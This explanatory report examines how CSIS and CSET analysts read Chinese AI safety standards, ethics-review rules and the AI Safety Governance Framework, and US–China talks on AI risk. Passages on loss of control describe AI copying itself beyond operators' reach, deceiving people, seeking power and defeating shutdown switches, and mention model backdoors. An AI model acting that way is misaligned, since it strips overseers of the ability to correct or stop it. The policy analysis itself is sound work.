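# CSIS and CSET on Chinese AI Safety Policy and US–China Talks on AI Risk

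## What are CSIS and CSET, and why do their views on AI talks with China matter?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) are policy research organizations in Washington, D.C. CSIS is an independent nonprofit that covers all of foreign and security policy. CSET is part of Georgetown University and studies new technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI). Both study China's AI policy and publish English translations of Chinese documents. Analysts at both have commented on the official US–China talks about AI risks, which began in 2024, lapsed, and resumed in 2026.

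The views of CSIS and CSET matter partly because most American officials cannot read a Chinese technical standard in the original, so they rely on others' translations and commentary to understand Beijing's rules. The two organizations' analysts also have direct access to lawmakers. CSET's Helen Toner, for example, testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026. Some analysts go on to work in government. In CSET's early years, former staff were already working at the National Security Council, at the White House science office and in Congress.

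### CSIS

Admiral Arleigh Burke and the scholar David Abshire founded CSIS at Georgetown in 1962. It left the university in 1987. It now has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defense, geopolitics, economic security and technology, and global development. General Joseph F. Dunford, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, became chief executive in 2026, succeeding John Hamre, who had run CSIS since 2000.

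AI talks with China are not the main subject of any one unit. The relevant work comes from five units and a translation project:

- The Wadhwani AI Center studies AI governance, economic competition and national security, including controls on chip exports. It opened in April 2023 with a $5 million commitment from Romesh Wadhwani, a software entrepreneur and CSIS trustee, and CSIS (2023) named Gregory C. Allen as its first director. Aalok Mehta has led it since November 2025. According to CSIS (2025), Mehta had worked on AI policy at Google and OpenAI, held posts at the White House, and earned a doctorate for work on US–China AI competition.
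- The Strategic Technologies Program covers cybersecurity, telecommunications and digital governance. Matt Pearl directs it, and Lauryn Williams is the deputy director.
- The Freeman Chair in China Studies, which dates from 1994, follows Chinese leadership politics and policymaking.
- Interpret: China, a Freeman Chair project since February 2022, translates Chinese articles, speeches and policy documents. The Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York paid for its launch.
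- The Project on Nuclear Issues, which dates from 2003, works on deterrence, escalation and arms control. Its director is Heather Williams (no connection with the deputy director above should be assumed).
- The Futures Lab, under Benjamin Jensen, uses AI in wargames and forecasting. Its backers include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Lockheed Martin, Meta and the AI company Scale AI.

CSIS has a wide range of donors, several of which have a stake in policy toward China. The United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are in the top band of its *U.S. and Allied/Partner Government* donors, at $250,000 and up. China is not on that list. The top band of the *Corporations* list includes weapons makers such as Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. US chip rules restrict sales to China by two companies lower on the list: ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, at $100,000 to $249,999,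 and Nvidia, the American designer of AI chips, at $50,000 to $99,999.

These donors have different interests. Taiwan's government has an interest in a firm American line toward Beijing, while Nvidia has an interest in selling more chips there. This doesn't prove that money shaped any particular paper. Readers can check whether a donor supported a specific project, since CSIS commits in its *Financial Information* to disclosing such support on the publication itself.

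### CSET

CSET is much smaller, with a staff of about 50, and for most of its existence it relied on one funder. Its launch grant was $55 million over five years, according to Good Ventures' *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker that also funds research on catastrophic risks from AI, recommended the grant. Open Philanthropy later added $42 million, which brought total funding for 2019 to 2025 above $100 million. Jason Matheny, a former head of the US intelligence community's research agency, led the center from 2019.

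CSET's donors have since changed. Its annual report for 2025 (CSET, 2026) lists Google.org and an individual donor, Craig Falls, in the top band ($1 million or more) and Nvidia in the lowest (under $15,000). It does not list Open Philanthropy among that year's donors.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had helped build CSET from the start, became its interim executive director in September 2025 after Dewey Murdick left. CSET's *Our Team* page now lists her as executive director.

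Several CSET teams work on China. The Peer Watch team studies how China acquires foreign technology and how it pursues artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental work). William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang are the center's senior specialists on Chinese science and technology. The Applications team examined nearly 3,000 AI-related defense contract awards to find out which companies supply the Chinese military. Sam Bresnick has written about those findings, and Hanna Dohmen comments on chips and export controls. Ben Murphy leads the translators.

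CSET also runs the Emerging Technology Observatory, a set of free public data tools. One of them, AGORA, is an archive of AI laws and standards from around the world. It includes an English copy of the *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) by TC260, China's national technical committee for cybersecurity standards. TC260 writes most of the country's AI safety standards.

Much of the work at both centers starts from rivalry with China. CSET called its first spring symposium, in 2025, "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition", and its governance team testified to a House committee on protecting American advantages in frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. CSIS asked Mehta's center to address "the future of U.S. leadership on AI". Analysts at either center who recommend working with Beijing on safety therefore usually study competition, which makes their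 recommendation more telling than the same one from a group that exists to promote dialogue.

### Translation and selection

CSET translates foreign documents for its own research and also takes outside requests. Its translations can lag well behind events in Beijing. In December 2025 the center listed its five most noteworthy translations of Chinese standards documents for generative AI. The quickest appeared five weeks after the Chinese original, and the slowest, a draft standard on training data, took nineteen months. By then China had already issued the final version, but CSET could find no public copy of its full text, so an American reading the translation in late 2025 was studying a draft that had been replaced.

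Wording is a further difficulty because the Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". It appears twice in the title of one standard that CSET translated, first in the ordinary term for cybersecurity and then in a phrase that could be translated as either "basic safety requirements" or "basic security requirements". An American specialist would associate "safety" with preventing accidents and "security" with keeping out attackers. Translators have to choose between them, and CSIS concedes on the Interpret: China site that translation "often requires subjective judgments".

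CSIS's choice of which documents to translate may matter more than how it words the translations. Its criteria for selecting texts for Interpret: China include how widely others cite them, whether they give the official line or a new argument, and whether they are signals to audiences in China or abroad. An academic study in the translation journal *Babel*, *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, compared 335 of the project's translations with their Chinese originals. It found the ideological slant less in systematic differences of wording than in selection and framing, which repeatedly presented China in terms of security competition and economic development.

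The study covers every subject in the archive, so it does not show that the AI documents are a skewed sample. It is still a reason to be careful about claims that "Beijing fears" something when the evidence is a handful of translated texts. American editors chose those texts because they expected American policymakers to find them useful.

### Whose views these are

Neither center has a single position on AI talks with China, so a view attributed to CSIS or CSET is really the view of the people who signed a particular text. CSET says in its *Funding Policy* that it does not advocate for policies, though its papers may contain researchers' own assessments of what would promote security. CSIS prints a notice on its publications that it takes no specific policy positions and that the views are the authors' own.

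On September 17, 2026, for example, Jensen and Yasir Atalan of the Futures Lab published a commentary titled "Don't Slow Down AI Development—Speed Up Benchmarking". Four days later, Christopher Collins and Mehta published a report on AI governance and the coming summit. CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026) lists that report alongside pieces by China and trade specialists. Neither pair has to share the other's view of how fast AI should advance.

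The kind of text also matters, because a research report sets out its evidence at length, a commentary argues a case in a few pages, and a remark to a reporter may be one sentence from a long conversation. In May 2026, for example, the *Los Angeles Times* quoted CSIS's Aalok Mehta in an article on how fears of an AI breakthrough were pushing the two governments to talk. The quotation is evidence of what Mehta thought that week and should not be treated as a CSIS study of the talks.

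### The main terms

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes harm on a very large scale, through misuse, accident, military escalation or loss of control. As an example of misuse, TC260 wrote in its 2024 framework that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design or acquire nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. For example, if a system has copied itself onto computers that its operators cannot find, switching off the original no longer stops it. TC260 included self-replication and attempts to seize control from humans among the future risks in the same framework.

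Official dialogue, or Track 1, means talks between governments, such as the meeting of US and Chinese officials in Geneva in May 2024. Unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, takes place between experts who do not speak for their governments. The Brookings Institution, another Washington research center, has held Track 2 meetings on AI and security with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Track 2 participants can test ideas that an official could not safely raise, but they cannot make binding commitments.

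Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. It includes the satellite that spots a missile launch and the officer who decides whether the signal is real. AI could be used at either point, with very different consequences.

Export controls here are US rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips, chipmaking tools and computing power. An example is a rule that requires Nvidia to get a license before it ships a certain chip to a Chinese data center.

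A confidence-building measure is a limited step that reduces the chance of rivals misreading each other. The standard example is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave their leaders a quick way to ask each other what was happening, though it removed no weapons.

### Cooperation or bargaining

Governments that face a common danger may still disagree about whether to treat it as a reason to cooperate or as a bargaining issue. Catastrophic AI risk is a reason to cooperate if both sides gain from reducing it, whatever else they dispute. For example, a channel for reporting a dangerous AI accident would be useful to Washington and Beijing even while they were imposing tariffs on each other. The same risk is a bargaining issue if a government seeks, withholds or trades safety commitments for advantage elsewhere. China might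 agree to common safety tests only in return for looser chip controls, or the United States might refuse to discuss safety until China gave way on trade. Diplomats use the term "linkage" when agreement on one issue depends on concessions in another.

Real negotiations often involve both. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, shared an interest in avoiding nuclear disaster but still haggled over who would give up more to avoid it. So it helps to see which consideration decides an analyst's recommendation.

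An author treats AI risk as a reason to cooperate when they identify a harm that would affect both countries and recommend a step worth taking even if the other side concedes nothing else. Advice to keep a safety channel open during a dispute over chips is strong evidence of this view, while a general remark that the two powers "should talk" is weak evidence, because it is easy to make and compatible with almost any motive.

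Conditional language suggests that an author sees talks as bargaining. The author may advise Washington to hold back talks until Beijing offers something, to use chip access as leverage for safety promises, or to judge a meeting by which side gained the advantage. Doubt about whether China would keep a promise is not a sign of bargaining, because a person can want an agreement for its own sake and still insist on a way to check compliance.

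Readers also need to distinguish description from advice. An analyst who reports that Beijing uses safety talks to seek relief from export controls may still think it would be a mistake for Washington to bargain the same way.

TC260's framework shows how easy it is to read too much into a text. One passage promotes international cooperation on AI safety. Another lists a supply-chain risk that "certain countries" may use export restrictions to disrupt the global AI industry. The complaint plainly refers to American policy, but neither passage makes cooperation depend on an end to the restrictions. An analyst who claimed that the framework links the two would need further evidence, perhaps from what Chinese officials asked for in the talks.

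The same caution applies to funders' statements. In June 2025 the Carnegie Corporation of New York gave CSIS a two-year grant for work on avoiding miscalculation between the United States and China, which the foundation described as the greatest risk to global peace over the coming decade. This clear statement of shared danger is Carnegie's, so it can't stand in for the conclusions in CSIS's own publications.

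### Five dates

- November 2023: Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet near San Francisco and agree to open government talks on AI.
- May 2024: US and Chinese officials hold the first of those talks, in Geneva.
- November 2024: Biden and Xi affirm that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- May 2026: Donald Trump and Xi meet in Beijing.
- September 2026: Trump and Xi meet again, at the White House.

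## What do the Chinese AI safety rules translated by CSET require?

Companies that offer chatbots, image generators and similar services to the public in mainland China must check their training data and their models' answers for 31 listed risks. They submit the results when they register the service with the regulator. Nearly all of the risks concern what a model writes or shows, such as calls for subversion, discrimination or defamation. One version of the rules also included a warning to be careful with AI that can deceive people or copy itself, but it did not require companies to test for this, and the national standard that followed does not include the warning.

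The main text is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The committee released it on February 29, and CSET published an English translation on April 4. It fills in the details of the Interim Measures, the regulation on generative AI that seven Chinese agencies issued in July 2023. The drafters included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and other companies that would have to pass the tests, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

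### How CSET chooses and annotates documents

AI safety is a small part of what CSET translates. In mid-2026 CSET published English versions of a plan for AI in education, a plan for the electronics industry and a list of 67 technologies that Beijing most wanted to commercialize. It later added a press release in which the Chinese government rejected American accusations that Chinese companies had trained models on the outputs of US frontier AI. Judging by these choices, CSET picks texts for their relevance to Chinese technology policy in general, and catastrophic risk is at most one consideration.

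CSET translated four successive versions of one set of rules for generative AI. The first is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), from October of that year, and the second is the technical document of February 2024. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) and the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) then turned the rules into a national standard. CSET translated both the draft standard, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), and the final text, SAMR and SAC's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Readers who don't know Chinese can therefore see what the drafters added and removed at each stage.

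An outside firm, Etcetera Language Group, translated all four, and Ben Murphy edited them. He spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency in roles including linguist, analyst and translation manager, according to CSET's *Ben Murphy*. Each translation opens with a one-paragraph summary by CSET, followed by links to the Chinese original and an archived copy. Footnotes explain difficult words. According to one, "foreign" training data includes data from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan, because the Chinese term means anything from outside the mainland's borders.

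CSET interprets the rules in its opening summary and uses the footnotes mostly for points about language. The summary's emphasis matters because a busy official may read only that part.

### What *anquan* covers

TC260's own English title for the document begins "Basic security requirements". CSET changed "security" to "safety", explaining in a footnote that the document deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate abuse or sabotage. SESEC's *China Issued the Technical Document on Basic Security Requirements*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, keeps the official wording.

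CSET's reasoning is sound for some provisions, such as those on inaccurate medical answers, but fits others less well. For example, TC260 tells providers to suspend users who repeatedly try to get illegal content from a model, which is deliberate abuse by CSET's definition.

China's binding "AI safety" requirements may be quite different from what an American reader expects. In American debates, the term often refers to catastrophic accidents or loss of control. The first risk on TC260's list is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. A chatbot can fail TC260's tests for reproducing copyrighted novels, but no test checks whether a model can copy itself onto another company's servers, so a model with that ability could pass them all.

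CSET's choice between "safety" and "security" also varies from one translation to another. A chapter titled "Training Data Security Requirements" in the draft national standard becomes "Training Data Safety Requirements" in the final standard, although the Chinese heading is almost certainly the same. Readers who use AGORA, CSET's public database, may not see the explanation, because the copy there, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, has a notice that it may omit translators' notes.

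### The 31 risks

TC260 sorts the risks into five groups. It suggests a minimum number of test questions for each group and, for two of the groups, a minimum number of keywords that filtering software should look for.

| Group | Risks | Examples | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
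| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | None set | 20 |
| Violations of others' rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | None set | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or critical infrastructure | None set | 20 |

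In its December 2025 Translation Snapshot, a list of translations, CSET concluded that the standards as a whole reflect the leadership's concern about content the Communist Party finds objectionable. CSET's examples range from criticism of one-party rule to hate speech, bullying, pornography, breaches of copyright and defamation.

The list of 31 risks only partly supports this finding. Most of them would be familiar to a European regulator, and calling copyright infringement something "the Party finds objectionable" makes an ordinary rule sound ideological. The keyword minimums support CSET better. The first group has 8 of the 31 risks but 1,600 of the 2,500 keywords that TC260 assigns to particular risks, while the last three groups have no assigned keywords. The rules therefore cover a wide range of concerns but call for the closest filtering on politics and public order.

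The Snapshot covers only standards for generative AI. It should not be read as CSET's judgment of everything Beijing has written about AI risk.

### Checks on training data and models

Before collecting data from a website or dataset, a provider must sample the material. If more than 5 percent contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which mainly means the 29 risks in the first four groups, the provider may not collect from that source. After collection, the provider checks the data again and may not train on it if it exceeds the same limit. In the October 2023 draft, TC260 wanted companies to keep a blacklist of sources that failed, but the later version replaced the blacklist with these two checks.

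The provider then tests the whole training set in two ways. Staff inspect at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent must be free of all 31 risks. The provider also uses keyword filters and classification models (software that sorts text or images into categories) to check at least 10 percent of the data, of which at least 98 percent must be free of those risks.

TC260 also requires providers to draw training data in each language and medium from several sources, and to balance any foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data. Providers may not use material that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, or data in which they have found copyright infringement or similar problems. They need people's consent before training on their personal information.

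TC260 requires the provider to test the finished model using a bank of at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and are designed to provoke bad answers. The provider draws at least 1,000 of these questions and evaluates the model's answers separately with human reviewers, keywords and a classification model. At least 90 percent of the answers must pass under each method.

Refusals have a separate test with two banks of at least 500 questions each. The model should refuse the questions in the first bank and answer those in the second. The provider draws at least 300 questions from each bank, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those drawn from the first and no more than 5 percent of those drawn from the second.

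The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". TC260 requires the model to discuss these subjects in answers that contain none of the listed risks, so a company cannot meet the content rules by training its chatbot to refuse all political questions.

TC260 treats any provision worded with "should" as a recommendation, and missing one does not affect the overall result. CSET's translation uses "should" for the sizes of the 2,000-question bank and the 10,000-entry keyword library, and for the per-risk minimums in the table. The 2024 document kept the pass rates mandatory but not the two overall sizes, which had been mandatory in the 2023 draft.

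### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on posts from a web forum and 10 million other documents. The limits below are TC260's, but the results are invented. TC260 sets no sample size for the two source checks, so the company chooses its own.

| Check | Sample | Limit | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum before collection | 2,000 posts | At most 5% bad | 80 bad (4%) | May collect |
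| Forum after collection | 5,000 posts | At most 5% bad | 300 bad (6%) | May not train on it |
| Other data, human check | 4,000 documents | At least 96% clean | 120 bad (97% clean) | Pass |
| Other data, software check | 1 million documents | At least 98% clean | 15,000 bad (98.5% clean) | Pass |
| Answers, human reviewers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 60 bad (94% clean) | Pass |
| Answers, keywords | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 40 bad (96% clean) | Pass |
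| Answers, classification model | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 120 bad (88% clean) | Fail |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) | Pass |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 24 refused (8%) | Fail |

The company drops the forum and keeps the rest of its data. The model's two failures are harder to fix. More cautious training would probably reduce the number of bad answers, but it would also make the chatbot refuse more legitimate questions, and it already refuses too many.

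If the company filed now, it would mark some provisions as "does not conform" in its report, explain how it plans to meet them, and conclude that overall it had partially met the requirements. TC260 does not say whether the regulator should then refuse to register the service.

The company may hire an outside assessor or run the tests itself. If it runs them itself, its legal representative and the heads of safety assessment and legal review must sign the report.

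### The clause on long-term risks

Chapter 4 of the February 2024 document tells providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to "deceive humans, self-replicate, and self-modify". TC260 also tells them to focus on the danger that someone uses generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. This passage may be evidence of shared concern about catastrophic AI risk.

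This shows that a Chinese standards body, working with the country's main AI companies, put these dangers in an official document, but it is weak evidence that companies acted on them. The 31 risks do not include AI systems deceiving humans or replicating themselves. The mandatory assessment covers Chapters 5 to 8, so providers do not have to report on this sentence in Chapter 4.

The wording changed twice across the four versions compared here. The last column shows another clause that was added and later removed, which required checking whether the supply of chips, software and computing power is secure and stable.

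| Version | Date of Chinese text | Long-term risks | Supply-chain check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | October 11, 2023 | No | No |
| Technical document | February 29, 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Draft national standard | May 17, 2024 | No | Yes |
| Final national standard | April 25, 2025 | No | No |

Both clauses were new in February 2024. CSET's one-paragraph summary of that version singled out the supply-chain check as a notable addition and did not mention deception, self-replication or weapons. A policymaker who read only the summary would have learned about China's concern for its chip supply but not its warning about dangerous AI, though one paragraph is weak evidence of CSET's priorities.

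Why did the warning disappear within eleven weeks? SAMR and SAC gave no reason in the draft standard. They described its purpose as a cybersecurity baseline for generative AI services, and long-term risks may have seemed out of place there. Companies in the drafting group may have objected to a duty that nobody could measure. It is also possible that TC260 had a better home in mind, since it returned to self-replication in its AI Safety Governance Framework that September. (The framework has since reached version 3.0, according to zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an online index.)

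Readers can date the deletion from a translation, but they would need drafting records or interviews with the people involved to choose between these explanations. They would need the same kind of evidence to tell whether the supply-chain check is a response to American export controls, which TC260 does not mention in the clause.

### The national standard

SAMR and SAC issued the final standard on April 25, 2025, and it took effect on November 1. The "/T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, means that it is recommended rather than mandatory. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilize people, and it supports their registration and testing.

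The 31 risks and the 5 percent limit for data sources are unchanged. Most of the other figures, including the samples of 4,000 documents and the refusal rates, are now in an appendix marked "for reference". The 2024 draft put all the pass rates in that appendix, but the final version moved one, the 90 percent rate for clean answers, back to the main text.

The national standard also loosened the rule on users who enter illegal or unhealthy information. Under the 2024 technical document, providers were to act against a user who did this three times in a row or five times in a day. Under the standard, providers set and announce their own limits.

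The rules expanded some of providers' duties, which now include regularly inspecting models for backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behavior. Models that run on a user's own phone or computer need a built-in safety module that checks their output against a keyword library and updates the library when the device goes online. The reference appendix also extends the test questions to every language and medium the service supports. These additions address security against attackers and content control, not the long-term risks that TC260 had named.

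### Compliance and disclosure

In the Snapshot, CSET said it was unclear how closely companies would follow the standards amid their rush to develop new models. CSET expressed the same doubt in May 2026, when it published its translation of the final standard and cited "cutthroat competition" among Chinese developers.

The doubt is reasonable, but it rests on an inference from market pressure, and CSET did not cite failed inspections, penalties or tests of Chinese chatbots. Companies also assess themselves, which is another reason for skepticism. But a company that wants to register a service must deal with a regulator that can ask for its report, so it has a reason to take the tests seriously even if nobody checks every answer.

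The text of a standard cannot settle this. Better evidence would include how many applications the regulator has rejected, what happened to companies that only partly met the requirements, and whether it has suspended any services. Outsiders could also ask a Chinese chatbot a few hundred questions of the kind TC260 describes and count the refusals. That would show how the model behaves, but the company might have trained it that way for commercial reasons or because of other censorship rules.

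Even the written rules are becoming harder to obtain. CSET reported in the Snapshot that China's standards body had become less transparent and often delayed releasing the full text of new standards for months. The final national standard appeared on TC260's website on June 30, 2025, two months after it was issued. In December, CSET had found no public full text of the final standards on training data or data annotation (the labeling of examples for training). Drafts can be unreliable substitutes for the final text, as the history of the long-term-risk clause shows.

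### The ethics review measures

Separate rules apply earlier, while researchers are still planning or building a system. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and ten other bodies published a draft for comment, the *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2025). The draft builds on general rules for all sciences, the *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2023) from the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST).

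CSET published its translation of the draft on May 12, 2026, about a month after China issued the trial version that replaced it. CSET said at the time that it was translating the newer text, but its publication list did not include that translation as of September. *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter Geopolitechs, includes an unofficial English version.

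The rules require an ethics review of AI research and development in mainland China that may pose ethical risks to human health, dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. The project leader applies to the ethics committee of their university, research institute, hospital or company. If there is no committee, or it lacks the expertise, an outside service center does the review. The application describes the algorithms, data sources and intended users. In the draft, MIIT also asked for an assessment of possible misuse and a plan to control the risks.

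At least five committee members must attend a full review, and together they must have expertise in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. The committee normally has 30 days to decide. Among other questions, it considers whether the people using a system can control it and intervene in its operation, which is the closest the measures come to addressing loss of control.

Three kinds of system need a second review by outside experts, whom a ministry or local government convenes:

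- systems that join humans and machines and strongly affect people's behavior, emotions or health
- models and applications that can mobilize public opinion or steer "social consciousness"
- highly autonomous decision-making systems in settings with risks to safety or health

Hospital software that adjusts drug doses without a doctor's approval would probably fall under the third category. A general chatbot might fall under the second, but MIIT allowed an exemption. A service may not need the experts' second review if it already has to register under the generative AI rules and ethical compliance is a condition of registration, so many of the best-known Chinese models could avoid that review.

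Approved projects face a follow-up review at least every 12 months, or every 6 months if they are on the list for second review. The draft has a faster procedure for emergencies such as a sudden public security incident. The committee should generally finish its review within 72 hours, or its preparatory work within 36 hours if outside experts must also review the project.

CSET's summary of the draft again emphasizes politics. It describes the purpose as confirming that technology does not endanger human lives or undermine "the Communist Party-led social order". MIIT's own phrase in the article on scope is "public order". CSET's version is a fair interpretation, given the category on public opinion, but a reader who took it for the ministry's wording would think the measures narrower than they are. They also deal with discrimination, explainability and physical safety.

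The trial version of April 2026 keeps the 30-day decision and both follow-up intervals. AI Safety China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), an issue of a newsletter by the Beijing-based organization Concordia AI, compared it with the draft and found few changes. The draft asked only institutions with suitable conditions to set up a committee, and the trial version drops that qualification. A service center may now carry out the first or second review of a project, but not both.

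How demanding the reviews are will depend on standards that two state institutes plan to write, covering matters such as risk assessment and the skills reviewers need. One of them, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was still preparing its own review center in August 2026, according to MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026).

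## Do the two centers think Beijing worries about losing control of AI?

At CSET, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang have attributed Beijing's interest in AI safety mainly to a wish to keep AI under the Communist Party's control. Two outside scholars writing for CSIS in 2024 also saw threats to the regime as Beijing's main concern. Neither pair looked closely at Chinese warnings that AI could escape all human control, which have since become more detailed. Sheehan and Singer (2025) examined those warnings in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, another Washington research organization. They concluded that Beijing may be starting to take such dangers seriously but still gives more weight to development.

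### Two versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 released version 1.0 of its *AI Safety Governance Framework* on September 9, 2024, and version 2.0 on September 15, 2025, both during China's annual cybersecurity week. Version 2.0 has since been replaced.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's most powerful internet and AI regulator, guided the project. For version 2.0, the national computer emergency response center brought together AI institutions, research institutes and companies, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgments.

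Neither version is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster.

| Subject | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI may acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans | Adds a sudden leap in intelligence, a principle of "preventing loss of control" and emergency shutdown |
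| Weapons misuse | AI may help non-experts design or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles | Adds that terrorists may get the knowledge from AI systems that retrieve documents |
| Open-source models | Flaws in foundation models may pass to models built on them; open-source release is desirable | Adds that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones |

In version 1.0, TC260 placed loss of control last among three "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. To counter these risks, it recommended filtering out discriminatory data and having emergency controls for AI in key sectors. It also advised users in those sectors to keep AI under human control, and proposed registering systems above some threshold of computing and reasoning ability. It did not suggest a way to detect or stop a system that was copying itself.

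The scenario in version 2.0 is more specific. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes how AI could make an unexpectedly large leap in intelligence and then acquire resources, replicate and seek power. A new appendix puts human control first among its principles for trustworthy AI, and TC260 suggests "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. These proposals are a real advance on just naming the danger, though an AI that replicates itself could defeat an off switch.

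The change on weapons is smaller than it looks. Sheehan and Singer call the new passage perhaps the most detailed Chinese government acknowledgment that AI training draws on knowledge with both civilian and military uses. But the countermeasure they quote, which is to keep sensitive data about such weapons out of training sets, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words.

TC260 had more to lose by warning about open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, because Chinese developers publish many of them and the government has generally supported the practice. But Sheehan and Singer found the proposed remedy unsatisfying, since TC260 says only that developers should do more to assess how flaws spread from one model to another.

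Chinese experts connected with the framework have described the change in strong terms. Hong Yanqing, a law professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the change brought existential risks into policy. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory called it a "major leap", according to China Daily (2025). Wang wrote that its purpose was to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. American analysts tend to treat these goals separately.

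AI "loss of control" is also a loosely defined term. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's security research center CISS, found no established definition of it in Chinese writing. TC260 uses the phrase both for AI that escapes human control and for weapons knowledge that reaches the wrong people, so counting how often it appears would be a poor measure of fear of runaway AI.

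### CSET's studies of Chinese AI research

The editors of CSET's AGORA database marked TC260's first version as especially important or interesting. Their one-sentence summary mentions a people-centered approach and cooperation among stakeholders, but not loss of control or weapons. The entry doesn't assess whether Beijing means what TC260 wrote.

*Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) is CSET's fullest account of Chinese expert opinion. It is about whether Chinese scientists think large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can lead to human-level general AI, rather than whether they worry about losing control of AI.

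They relied mainly on public statements by senior scientists at leading institutes, supplemented by government plans, and on research papers from 2021 onward with mainly Chinese authors. They did not explain how they chose the statements. They found 35 of the papers through a keyword search of CSET's own database for general AI and large language models, and 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 of these 78 as off topic. A specialist reviewed the other 63 and picked out 24 as examples of work on the models' weaknesses.

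The team found that an influential part of China's AI community doubts that large language models are enough. Many of these scientists want to combine them with brain-inspired designs, or with robots that learn by acting in the physical world. Tang Jie's doubts are stronger evidence than Zhu Songchun's, because Tang founded the language-model company Zhipu, while Zhu founded a Beijing institute on the premise that such models are a dead end.

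This method cannot show how many Chinese researchers fear losing control of AI, because the team did not search for papers about safety. The team also chose the 24 papers as examples because they address the models' shortcomings, so the papers don't show how common doubts about the models are.

The study discusses safety near the end, arguing that Beijing probably supports alternatives partly because large models are inherently hard to control and therefore hard to censor. It says the government's early concern with *anquan* "should be understood in this context".

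Hannas and colleagues' main example is Zhu's proposal to build values into an AI system, so that it behaves well without having its answers constantly corrected. They argue that this would also address the Chinese leadership's fear that large models could undermine its rule.

The explanation is plausible and fits the emphasis on political content in China's generative AI standards. But the authors infer the leadership's motives largely from one scientist's program. They also use "uncontrollability" to mean that nobody can fully predict or explain a model's output. That could worry Beijing both because it makes models harder to censor and because engineers can't be sure a model will obey a command to stop.

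Other CSET work emphasizes competition. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) identified ten major Chinese efforts to reach general AI through large language models, according to a later statement by Chang on Senator Chuck Schumer's website. *China's Cognitive AI Research*, which drew on peer-reviewed Chinese papers, concluded that China is pursuing broadly capable AI as state policy and wants a "first mover advantage", according to CSET's summary. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes the United States and China as racing toward general AI.

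These findings are about what Beijing wants to build. A government can want general AI and also worry about controlling it, so the findings don't settle whether Beijing has that worry.

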